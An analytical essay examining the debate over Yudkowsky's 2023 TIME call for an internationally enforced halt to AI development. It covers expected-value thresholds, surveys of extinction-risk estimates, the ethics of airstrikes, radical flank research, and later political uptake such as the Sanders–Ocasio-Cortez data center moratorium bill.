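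These explanations are hard to separate because the proposals differ in all of these ways at once. They also appeared at different times. In March 2023, most people had only just heard of ChatGPT. By the time Stokes published his report, AI was far more capable and armies had already bombed data centers, so a proposal that sounded mad in 2023 could now sound merely aggressive.

Hartung's main objection would apply to Yudkowsky too. He thought it was reckless to bomb data centers over how somebody "might or might not" use them. Solana made a similar complaint about evidence. Bombing data centers would differ in this respect from Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, because nuclear bombs had already destroyed two cities by then.

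## How much does the verdict depend on the probability of extinction?

The verdict on a militarily enforced halt depends on both the probability that AI will cause extinction and how much of that danger a halt would remove. Many of the people who argued about the TIME essay in 2023 thought their disagreement depended only on the probability. On this view, threatening to bomb a rogue data center is sensible if AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and reckless if it probably won't.

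### The numbers people gave

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter who called bombing Chinese data centers "suicidal" thought the plan made sense for anyone who put the chance of doom under business as usual above 99%. The commenter put it below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level. A LessWrong reader who estimated about 1% wrote that nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged" at those odds, but that at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists" (the rebels who destroy all thinking machines in the *Dune* novels). A supporter of the halt agreed that "full speed ahead!" would be the right answer at 1%.

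The 99% figure came from the commenters; Yudkowsky gave no percentage in the essay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects individual estimates, lists his as above 95%.

Others thought the exact probability mattered much less. One LessWrong member found it "very weird" that the difference between 10% and 90% could decide the question. Another, whose estimate was about 5%, saw little difference in policy between 5% and 50%. Someone reminded the reader with the 1% estimate that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, but concluded only that this would justify decades of safety research.

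The critic whose estimate was below 20% asked two questions that are more useful than more estimates. How likely is a large nuclear war if the United States bombs a Chinese data center? How much of the risk from AI would the policy remove?

### A worked example

Let *p* be the chance that AI causes extinction if there is no halt, and *e* the share of that chance that an enforced halt would remove. Let *q* be the chance of nuclear war that the halt adds, and *r* the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The halt lowers expected harm (harm weighted by its probability) if

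*p* × *e* > *q* × *r*

The threshold for *p* is therefore *q* × *r* divided by *e*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the halt adds a 5% chance of nuclear war, that the war would be half as bad as extinction, and that the halt removes half the risk from AI. Then *q* × *r* is 0.025, and dividing by 0.5 gives a threshold of 5%. If the halt removes only a twentieth of the risk, perhaps because a large country keeps training in secret, the threshold rises to 50%. Someone who puts *p* at 20% should support the first halt and oppose the second.

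One LessWrong skeptic accepted that an overwhelmingly important goal can justify drastic measures, but objected to the plan because they doubted that bombing GPU clusters abroad would do much for AI safety.

The formula overstates the deaths from war when *p* is high, because it includes people who would have died from AI anyway. If the two disasters are independent and each death counts only once, the threshold becomes *q* × *r* divided by *e* + *q* × *r* × (1 − *e*). This hardly changes the 5% threshold but lowers the 50% threshold to 34%.

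Varying *e* and *q* separately is also misleading, because both depend on who joins the treaty. The last two rows of the table show what might happen with and without China in the treaty.

| Illustrative case | *e* | *q* | *r* | Threshold for *p* | Threshold, counting each death once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The halt removes half the risk | 50% | 5% | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| The halt removes a twentieth of the risk | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 50% | 34% |
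| The United States and China both join | 50% | 1% | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| China stays out and the allies threaten it | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | Above 100% | 69% |

In the last case, the halt isn't justified under the simple formula even if extinction is certain. Under the corrected version, it is justified if the probability of extinction is above 69%, because a war destroys much less if everyone is going to die anyway. This supports the commenters who thought near-certain doom could justify almost anything. But only a very pessimistic person would accept that version of the plan, while accepting the one that includes China takes hardly any pessimism. The calculation can't settle whether an ultimatum would make a holdout give way, because both *e* and *q* depend on the answer.

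The calculation also leaves out what the world would lose by stopping. The reader with the 1% estimate thought that restricting AI could delay life-extending medicine by years or decades, leading to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. This is very speculative, but if a halt did lead to a billion deaths, about an eighth of the world's population, including them in the first case would raise the threshold from 5% to 30%.

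Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, was more worried about liberty. He argued that people could train a dangerous system on ordinary processors as well as GPUs, so governments would end up inspecting all computation and banning encryption. MIRI's later draft is much narrower, since it covers large collections of specialized chips. However, better algorithms would pressure governments to lower the limits, which makes his worry more reasonable for a halt that lasts decades.

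### What do researchers estimate?

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

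At least half of these researchers therefore gave estimates above the 5% threshold, and at most about a quarter gave estimates above 34%. If they accepted the illustrative numbers, most should favor a halt that removed half the risk, and most should oppose one that removed only a twentieth.

The survey question differs from *p* in two ways. It covers loss of power as well as extinction, which makes the answers higher. But respondents also answer for the future they expect, which includes the possibility that governments act in time, so their estimates for a world without a halt might be higher.

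The sample has problems too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. It thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it sampled. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the same general question. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean toward alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the question, and that all three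 versions had medians of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from one leading question, but it isn't evidence about the people who didn't respond to the invitation.

Forecasters on another panel were more optimistic. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction would be one such catastrophe, so each expert's estimate for extinction should be no higher. The median estimate for extinction would therefore be below the 5% threshold if progress is slow, but could be on either side of it if progress is rapid. The question leaves out a future in which people survive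 but permanently lose control.

People who work on AI safety tend to give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, which is close to what *p* means here.

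Some experts won't give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts about the risk before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put it at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

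National security experts answered a slightly different question in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). A majority thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the six-month letter, supported the survey. A government would consult people like these before any airstrike, but they could find the risk intolerable without wanting to bomb another country over it.

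### Acting on an outlier's estimate

Yudkowsky's estimate is far above the median in all of these surveys. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people who know they are outliers among experts should be cautious about extreme actions, even if they are still 99% confident after allowing for the disagreement. Otherwise, anyone who is sure enough will take extreme action, even when most experts think it will do harm.

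The same member gave the best reply, which was that Yudkowsky was recommending extreme action to governments rather than taking it himself, and governments would also hear from experts closer to the median. This seems right, and it means a government shouldn't use his estimate of the probability of extinction. It might use something like 10%, which, on the illustrative figures, would justify an effective halt but not an ineffective one.

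Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, is an outlier in the other direction; *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01%. A government that ignored Yudkowsky for being unrepresentative would have to ignore LeCun too.

One LessWrong member worried that readers of the essay wouldn't know how unusual Yudkowsky was. The essay describes "the insider conversation" as parents grieving for children who will not grow up, and the member objected that this family was at the "absolute extreme end of what insiders think". Another member thought the passage still brought the public closer to the truth, because most people had no idea that experts took extinction seriously at all. That member guessed that most people building AGI put the risk above about 5%. The later survey makes this plausible for AI researchers in general, but 5% is far below the near-certainty in the essay.

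### Distrust of the calculation

Some readers didn't want to decide such a question by multiplying guesses. One wrote on LessWrong that "We aren't gods" and that expected value was the wrong way to think about it. This reader also thought people were treating nuclear war as if it would reset the risk from AI. The survivors could still build dangerous AI later, would probably find it harder to cooperate, and might hate the idea of alignment if it had caused the war. A war could therefore undo some of the safety the halt was meant to provide.

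Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection to claims of doom. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". If nobody can test estimates of the probability of extinction, a government that wants a war can pick an estimate that supports one.

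The reply is that governments already act on risks that nobody can test by repeated trials. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of aid to Ukraine, which many people thought was worth it even though it may have slightly raised the risk of nuclear war. Deciding not to enforce a halt also depends on a guess about AI. And because Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely result, his argument doesn't rely on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, which is where expected-value reasoning is least trustworthy.

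That argument justifies making estimates, but it gives little reason to trust any particular one. Another forum member thought the proposal was too vague to judge whether it would lead to nuclear devastation, and wished Yudkowsky had worked out a detailed plan with AI policy experts before writing in TIME. A cautious government could also require that a plan do more good than harm under a wide range of estimates. A treaty that included both the United States and China might meet that requirement, but a threat against China probably would not.

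### Killing bystanders

Many people think it is wrong to kill innocent people even to save more lives. For them, the airstrike isn't permissible just because it is expected to save more people than it kills. The strike might kill technicians and guards, and retaliation might kill millions of people who had nothing to do with the data center.

A LessWrong member argued that the strike would not breach "any reasonable deontology" (a moral theory based on duties and limits rather than on total good or harm), giving the example of a dictator who violates a clear treaty by building something that might kill far more people than the airstrike. This is persuasive for the strike itself, especially if the coalition warns the staff to leave, because the coalition's aim is to destroy the chips, not to kill people. But the dictator in the example has broken a treaty, so the argument doesn't carry over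 directly to a country that never signed one.

Deaths from retaliation are harder to excuse. A coalition that expected nuclear retaliation and attacked anyway, as in Yudkowsky's example of Russia, would share responsibility for them, though the country that chose to retaliate would bear much of the blame.

Some moral philosophers who accept strict limits on killing make an exception when the alternative is a catastrophe. The probability of extinction then matters again, but lower expected harm alone would not justify an attack. The coalition would need strong evidence that the data center was about to produce something deadly and that only an attack would stop it.

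### Future generations

Haldar also objected to how some longtermists count future lives. He cited an estimate from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that about 10⁵⁸ human minds could one day exist. Compared with that number, a billion deaths today seem negligible, an effect Haldar called "guilt-laundering".

In the worked example, *r* depends on whether future people count. If only people alive now count, a war that killed half of them would be half as bad as extinction. If future people count too and the survivors rebuild, the war would be much less than half as bad. Lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the second case's threshold from 50% to 5%. With Bostrom's number, *r* for a war that killed a billion people would be about 10⁻⁴⁹, and almost any chance of extinction would justify the war, so Haldar is right to be suspicious of the method.

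But the case for a halt doesn't depend on those future people. The essay is mainly about people already alive, including children, and an *r* of 0.5 gives future generations no weight. With that value, an effective halt still passes at a 5% probability of extinction. Yudkowsky also seems to care about the distant future, since he wrote in a deleted tweet of survivors "reaching the stars someday".

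Counting future generations doesn't always favor the airstrike either. If a nuclear war left the survivors unable to rebuild, or more likely to build dangerous AI later, most of that future could be lost anyway, and *r* would be close to 1.

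## Did people who shared the fear think it should have been said?

People who already feared AI disagreed about whether Yudkowsky should have published the TIME essay as written, and both sides were mostly guessing how other people would react. Some thought he owed the public his honest opinion, including the part about airstrikes. Others shared much of his fear but expected the airstrike sentence to make AI safety look crazy and make everyone else's work in the field harder.

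### The case for plain speech

Yudkowsky gave some of his reasons for speaking openly in the essay itself. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the risk of extinction, reacted by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously. He thought such people deserved to hear how bad the situation was and should not be told that a six-month moratorium could fix it. He also thought a request as large as his could succeed only if policymakers realized that their own children would die if they did what was politically easy.

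A member of the Effective Altruism Forum described two strategies that help explain the split. One was to speed up alignment research and stay friendly with the big AI companies. The other was to get governments to slow AI development everywhere, even if that angered the companies. The member thought the essay helped the second strategy and that developers would have to comply if the public and governments became alarmed enough. Anyone who preferred the first strategy had much more reason to regret the essay.

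Some LessWrong readers liked that Yudkowsky had asked for so much. One noticed that many people on Hacker News, a technology forum, suspected the six-month letter was a ploy by companies that had fallen behind in AI. That would be hard to suspect of someone who wanted to close the whole industry. This reader still planned to sign the six-month letter, but would have preferred one in which laboratories and governments promised to stop if enough others did.

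Another reader at first thought the airstrike was an unhelpful detail, because Yudkowsky could have written "make it illegal" without saying how the ban would be enforced. The reader later wondered whether Yudkowsky had been right to include it. Politicians often promise long prison sentences for people who break the laws they propose, and this may make voters keener on those laws. But voters don't expect to serve those sentences, whereas they might well die in a war over a data center.

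Supporters also hoped that a very large request would make smaller ones look moderate. One forum member doubted that extreme arguments put people off a cause, and thought the little evidence available suggested they could increase support for more moderate groups. The same member thought almost any publicity was good while most people had never heard of AI risk, though this might change within months or years.

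### Yudkowsky's reasons for naming the airstrike

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for mentioning the airstrike. Some treaties go unenforced, and he thought this one had to be enforced. He also expected that if he left enforcement out, critics would say he hadn't realized that somebody might have to enforce "his pretty treaty". Finally, he wanted the great powers to make their fear of superintelligence so plain that no country would start a war by misreading them.

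The last reason is a good one for governments that have signed a treaty and are warning a holdout, but a weaker one for a private citizen to be blunt in a magazine when no treaty exists. The second reason held up only in part. Critics could hardly call him naive about enforcement after he had mentioned an airstrike, but some still misdescribed the proposal. Vice, for example, reported a threat to "nuke" countries.

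The first is more convincing, because if a halt depends on force, people should know that before they decide whether to support it. But he could have said so in a longer, calmer passage that included the diplomacy, the sanctions and the word "conventional" that he and his colleagues added later. Many of his sympathizers complained about this kind of detail.

### The case against

One forum member was "deeply concerned" about the essay. The member didn't think the proposal would work, and expected that its failure would damage the field's credibility and that it would become harder to work with people who sympathized with alignment research but wanted to use AI to improve the world. The member thought speeding up alignment research might be an easier message to spread than a long-term ban. The same member became more hopeful on learning that Jeff Bezos had followed Yudkowsky on Twitter.

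Another member thought the proposals would get everyone else who worried about AI labeled as Luddites and fearmongers, especially if decades passed with no sign of an apocalypse. Even the member who had described the two strategies worried that people might ignore the next warning if AI kept improving and nothing very bad happened for a few years.

A more relaxed member replied, in effect, that nobody could control what the public heard about AI risk, because the issue affects everyone and many people would comment on it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was already talking about the risks, as were Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. So if Yudkowsky lost credibility, the others wouldn't necessarily lose theirs.

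The essay angered at least one AI developer. Yudkowsky had written that many researchers expected a catastrophe but carried on because others would continue without them. The developer, a forum member, called this false and wrote, "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be." One of Yudkowsky's defenders insisted from experience that there were many such researchers. Another member, who often spoke to people at laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind, couldn't recall meeting anyone working on AGI who put the chance of doom above 50%. But estimates between 0.1% and 10% were common, and this member saw little moral difference between a 5% and a 50% risk of killing everyone. The developer was offended by the essay's account of researchers' motives, so removing the mention of an airstrike would not have prevented the offense.

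The forum member who wanted a detailed plan had a more practical complaint. AI policy experts could have helped Yudkowsky define a rogue data center and set out the steps to take before an attack, as MIRI's draft treaty later did. But TIME had given him one day, and a careful plan would have missed the week when people were discussing the six-month letter. Another member was happy for the plan to come after the essay, which they hoped would convince people that a pause was good. They wanted others to write sound rules for AI hardware and then campaign for the best proposal, first in the United States and then internationally.

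### Four friends, one laboratory and Twitter

One forum member tested the essay on four friends who weren't involved in effective altruism, didn't work on AI and didn't live in the Bay Area. All four thought there should be more safeguards or slower development. The first couldn't easily see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' concern seriously. The second agreed that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous, but found the essay overwrought and thought the argument skipped steps. The third said disagreeing with Yudkowsky would be like an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist. The fourth thought the tone was a little over the top and still expected AI to make the world better.

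This was a sensible thing to try, and other forum members thanked the person who did it, but it is very weak evidence. Even if only half of all readers would react this way, four picked at random would all do so one time in sixteen. These four were the person's friends, chosen as smart and reasonable, rather than a random sample. At least two also deferred to Yudkowsky's expertise and may not have known how far his view was from that of most experts.

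The summary of the friends' reactions doesn't mention the airstrike either, so the test provides almost no evidence about the sentence people were arguing over. The friends had more trouble with the missing steps in the argument. A LessWrong reader similarly complained that Yudkowsky hadn't really made the case for AI risk in the essay.

A LessWrong commenter wrote that the prevailing response they had seen within a leading AGI laboratory was that Yudkowsky "came off as an unhinged lunatic". The commenter thought ordinary people don't respond well to calls to drop bombs, even when the call follows logically from what the writer believes. In the commenter's view, the real disagreement was about the probability of doom, and the essay had failed to get that across.

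This is one anonymous person's impression of colleagues or acquaintances at a laboratory they didn't name. It is a useful hint about how AI developers felt, and it supports the worry that the essay would make cooperation with them harder. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary people, because the essay proposed to shut down the work the developers did for a living. The commenter contrasted the developers' reaction with "pretty uniform praise" from rationalists, but others replied that the rationalist community was divided.

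Forum members also disagreed about the reaction on Twitter. One thought it seemed "okay so far". Another replied with links to 19 critical tweets, in case the two of them were seeing very different feeds. The first had searched for the essay's web address, sorted by date, and still thought the negative responses were a minority. Neither method is reliable, because 19 hostile tweets are easy to find about almost anything famous, and searching for the address misses everyone who mocked the essay without linking to it.

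### Does a radical demand help the moderates?

There is better evidence on whether a movement's radicals help or hurt its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Radicals may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look bad. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate change with 1,656 (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022).

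Each participant read about two activist groups. The researchers separately varied the first group's demands and tactics. Its demands were either moderate, such as phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or radical, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year. Its tactics were either moderate, such as peaceful marches, or radical, such as damaging companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars. Participants then read about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone, and rated how much they supported it.

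In two experiments, radical tactics by one group slightly raised support for a more moderate group. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both increases were about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical demands did not significantly affect support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they made the radical group much less popular.

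| What the first group changed, in the animal rights experiment | Support for that group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| From moderate to radical tactics | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| From moderate to radical demands | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | No significant change |

These results count against the hope that a large request makes smaller ones look moderate. Yudkowsky made a radical demand, though his tactic, writing for a magazine, was not radical. Participants who read a radical demand did not rate the moderate group's demands as significantly less radical than other participants did. If the TIME essay worked the same way, it would have reduced support for Yudkowsky without making the six-month letter more attractive.

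The comparison isn't exact. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included advocating violence against farmers and meat producers, along with blocking traffic and dousing streets in blood. A reader who took the essay as a call for violence might therefore have reacted to it as a radical tactic. But Yudkowsky was calling for governments to act, and the researchers didn't test advocating violence separately from the other tactics. They also measured support for activist groups among paid online participants, which may not predict how officials respond to two proposals for AI policy.

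Simpson and colleagues also warned that their design may have made a benefit to moderates more likely to appear, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. They expected the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convinced the public that a movement's radicals and moderates were the same.

Other studies also give moderates some reason for hope, but they mostly concern tactics. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles about nonviolent, violent or mixed protests. In a British experiment with 485 participants, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455, it reduced support for the radicals.

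For *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. The lab found that radical tactics could increase support for a more moderate organization, Friends of the Earth. But it thought this might work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates.

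People couldn't easily tell moderates from radicals in AI safety in March 2023. The movement was small, the essay appeared only a day after the release of the six-month letter, and The Independent confused the two. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 adults in Austria, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals. On this evidence, sympathizers who publicly criticized the airstrike proposal may have done more for the moderate side than those who kept quiet to preserve unity.

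Yudkowsky wasn't trying to help the moderates. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he would call his book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he described anything else as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". A radical can help moderates without meaning to, but his attitude makes it hard to defend the essay as a bargaining tactic.

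### What sympathizers said later

The most serious claim of damage came in late 2025 from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said he had tried the year before to persuade someone to start funding AI safety. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and "could double AI safety philanthropy if they wanted to". The conversation went badly because the person equated AI safety with stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing an idea they considered dumb. MacAskill guessed that the TIME essay was a big factor.

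It is only a guess, and by 2024 the potential donor could have heard calls to stop AI from many other people. But the damage could still have been large, because one such donor might matter more to safety research than thousands of ordinary readers. A forum member replied that anyone who thinks stopping AI is a dumb idea probably doesn't take the risk seriously, and that people have to try for a pause whether or not it is realistic.

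MacAskill was "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's message did more good than harm. He thought an AI takeover was far less likely than they did and preferred to pursue many smaller measures at once. He feared that their message would draw people away from those measures, or convince them that they were doomed because a decades-long ban would never happen. One LessWrong reader had reacted to the TIME essay this way in 2023, asking whether an impossible thirty-year delay meant that people "might as well play with AGI while we can". But MacAskill added that the danger of defeatism didn't justify misleading people about one's views. Yudkowsky's defenders had made a similar argument about the essay.

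In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that MacAskill seemed to agree with MIRI on most of what it cared about, such as monitoring computing power and perhaps slowing down at some point. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed that much weaker claims than near-certain extinction mattered most for deciding what to do. But he objected that the book centered on the stronger claim, which he and MacAskill thought it had failed to justify. If both men are right, that claim may have lost MIRI the support of people who already agreed with much of its policy.

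Yudkowsky's bluntness may have helped him with some politicians. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalled that they had asked him about a national ban on new data centers until there were sensible regulations. He told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words had plausibly made a difference. This is his own account of a private exchange, and the exchange didn't involve an airstrike.

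Other sympathizers were glad somebody was making the extreme case even though they didn't accept it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, found the 2025 book overconfident and warned about the downsides of shutting AI development down. But he worried that people weren't yet frightened enough of AI, and *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him calling the book "a much-needed missing piece".

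## How much of the call entered mainstream politics and opinion?

Within a few months of the TIME essay, politicians were repeating a much weaker form of its warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The demand for a halt took longer to enter politics. By late 2026, two American bills included parts of it, but neither had become law. No legislator, party or government is known to have endorsed an airstrike on a rogue data center.

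### The warning of extinction

On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the essay appeared, Sam Altman, the head of the leading AI company, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered mostly about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". The senators hardly discussed the 2015 statement, although it was much like Yudkowsky's prediction.

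Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at a summit in Britain that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though their declaration did not mention extinction.

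Signing the one-sentence statement required accepting only a small part of Yudkowsky's essay. A person who put the risk at 1% could sign it, and so could the people trying to build superhuman AI.

By 2026 the warning had reached a US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, whose findings quote Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent" chance that AI will wipe us out. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, also held a panel on the danger that spring. All four panelists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Two of them were Chinese, and one, Zeng Yi, agreed that uncontrolled AI is a substantial threat to humanity, according to a transcript published by Pekingnology. This is weak evidence against the assumption, common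 in 2023, that nobody in China would see the danger, though it doesn't show what the Chinese government thinks.

Sanders complained at the panel that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat. That is a little unfair, since Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had testified there in July 2023, but Congress had passed no law to address the threat.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

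The leading laboratories did not adopt the six-month pause, and no government imposed one. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not limit them. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The idea of tracking chips gained more political support. In 2025, Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location. This resembles Yudkowsky's demand to track every GPU, but Cotton's aim was to keep American chips out of China, and the United States had already restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before the essay was published.

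The demand for an outright stop returned in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed it. So did the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

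This proposal is much closer to the TIME essay than the six-month letter was. It has no time limit and would be permanent if the scientific consensus never came. But it targets only superintelligence, while Yudkowsky's halt would cover every large training run. A company could therefore sincerely say that its next model would fall short of superintelligence and carry on. The signatories also didn't specify how anyone should enforce the prohibition.

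Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had come out a month before and became a New York Times bestseller. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; the security expert Bruce Schneier; the actor Stephen Fry; and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center.

Shanahan, a general with direct experience of military AI, endorsed the book on its jacket but did not accept its conclusion. He wrote that he was skeptical that current AI development would lead to extinction, though he admitted that this might be a failure of imagination. He thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. Not everyone who praised or bought the book can be counted as a supporter of the airstrikes it proposed.

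In 2026 people inside the industry began asking for restraint. Bernie Sanders said that more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies had warned in July of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems (NDTV, *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*, 2026). He was apparently referring to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

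Amodei followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Three years earlier, it would have seemed far-fetched for both men to publicly favor slowing down. Their position still fell short of Yudkowsky's call, because pacing AI development allows it to continue and he wanted it to stop.

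### The bill that Yudkowsky says he influenced

Yudkowsky said that politicians added a ban on GPU exports to a bill after talking to him, but he did not name the bill. The only close match is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced it with him and introduced the House version in June.

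Section 3 would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and share its benefits. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. New data centers would have to create union jobs and could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.

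Section 4 is the part of the bill that reflects Yudkowsky's objection to a ban in only one country. It would ban the export of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the purpose is to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to "build an AI that destroys the planet".

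The timing is also plausible. Section 4 was already in the text Sanders introduced, so the change would have happened while his staff were drafting it. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that Sanders had been calling for a halt to data center construction before he had a bill. Still, the identification is an inference, and neither sponsor has publicly confirmed that Yudkowsky was involved.

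If Yudkowsky did influence section 4, the bill changed his idea quite a bit. He wanted other countries to stop dangerous training, but the bill requires their laws to be comparable to all the American ones, including those on electricity bills and union labor. On a literal reading, a country could ban superintelligence outright and still fail the test because it subsidized a data center. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* points out that almost every country, including China, would be unable to buy the chips at first. The ban would stop American exports, but it wouldn't stop another country from making its own chips.

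The bill would also let companies keep training models in their existing data centers, though not upgrade them, whereas Yudkowsky's TIME essay called for those data centers to be shut down.

Extinction plays only a small part in the sponsors' case for the bill, so someone could support it without ever having thought about superintelligence. Sanders's announcement included "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe AI products might threaten. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, ends the same sentence with "long-term economic and social stability" instead. Her own statement mentioned the "existential harm" AI poses to society, but her examples were surveillance of Americans by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills.

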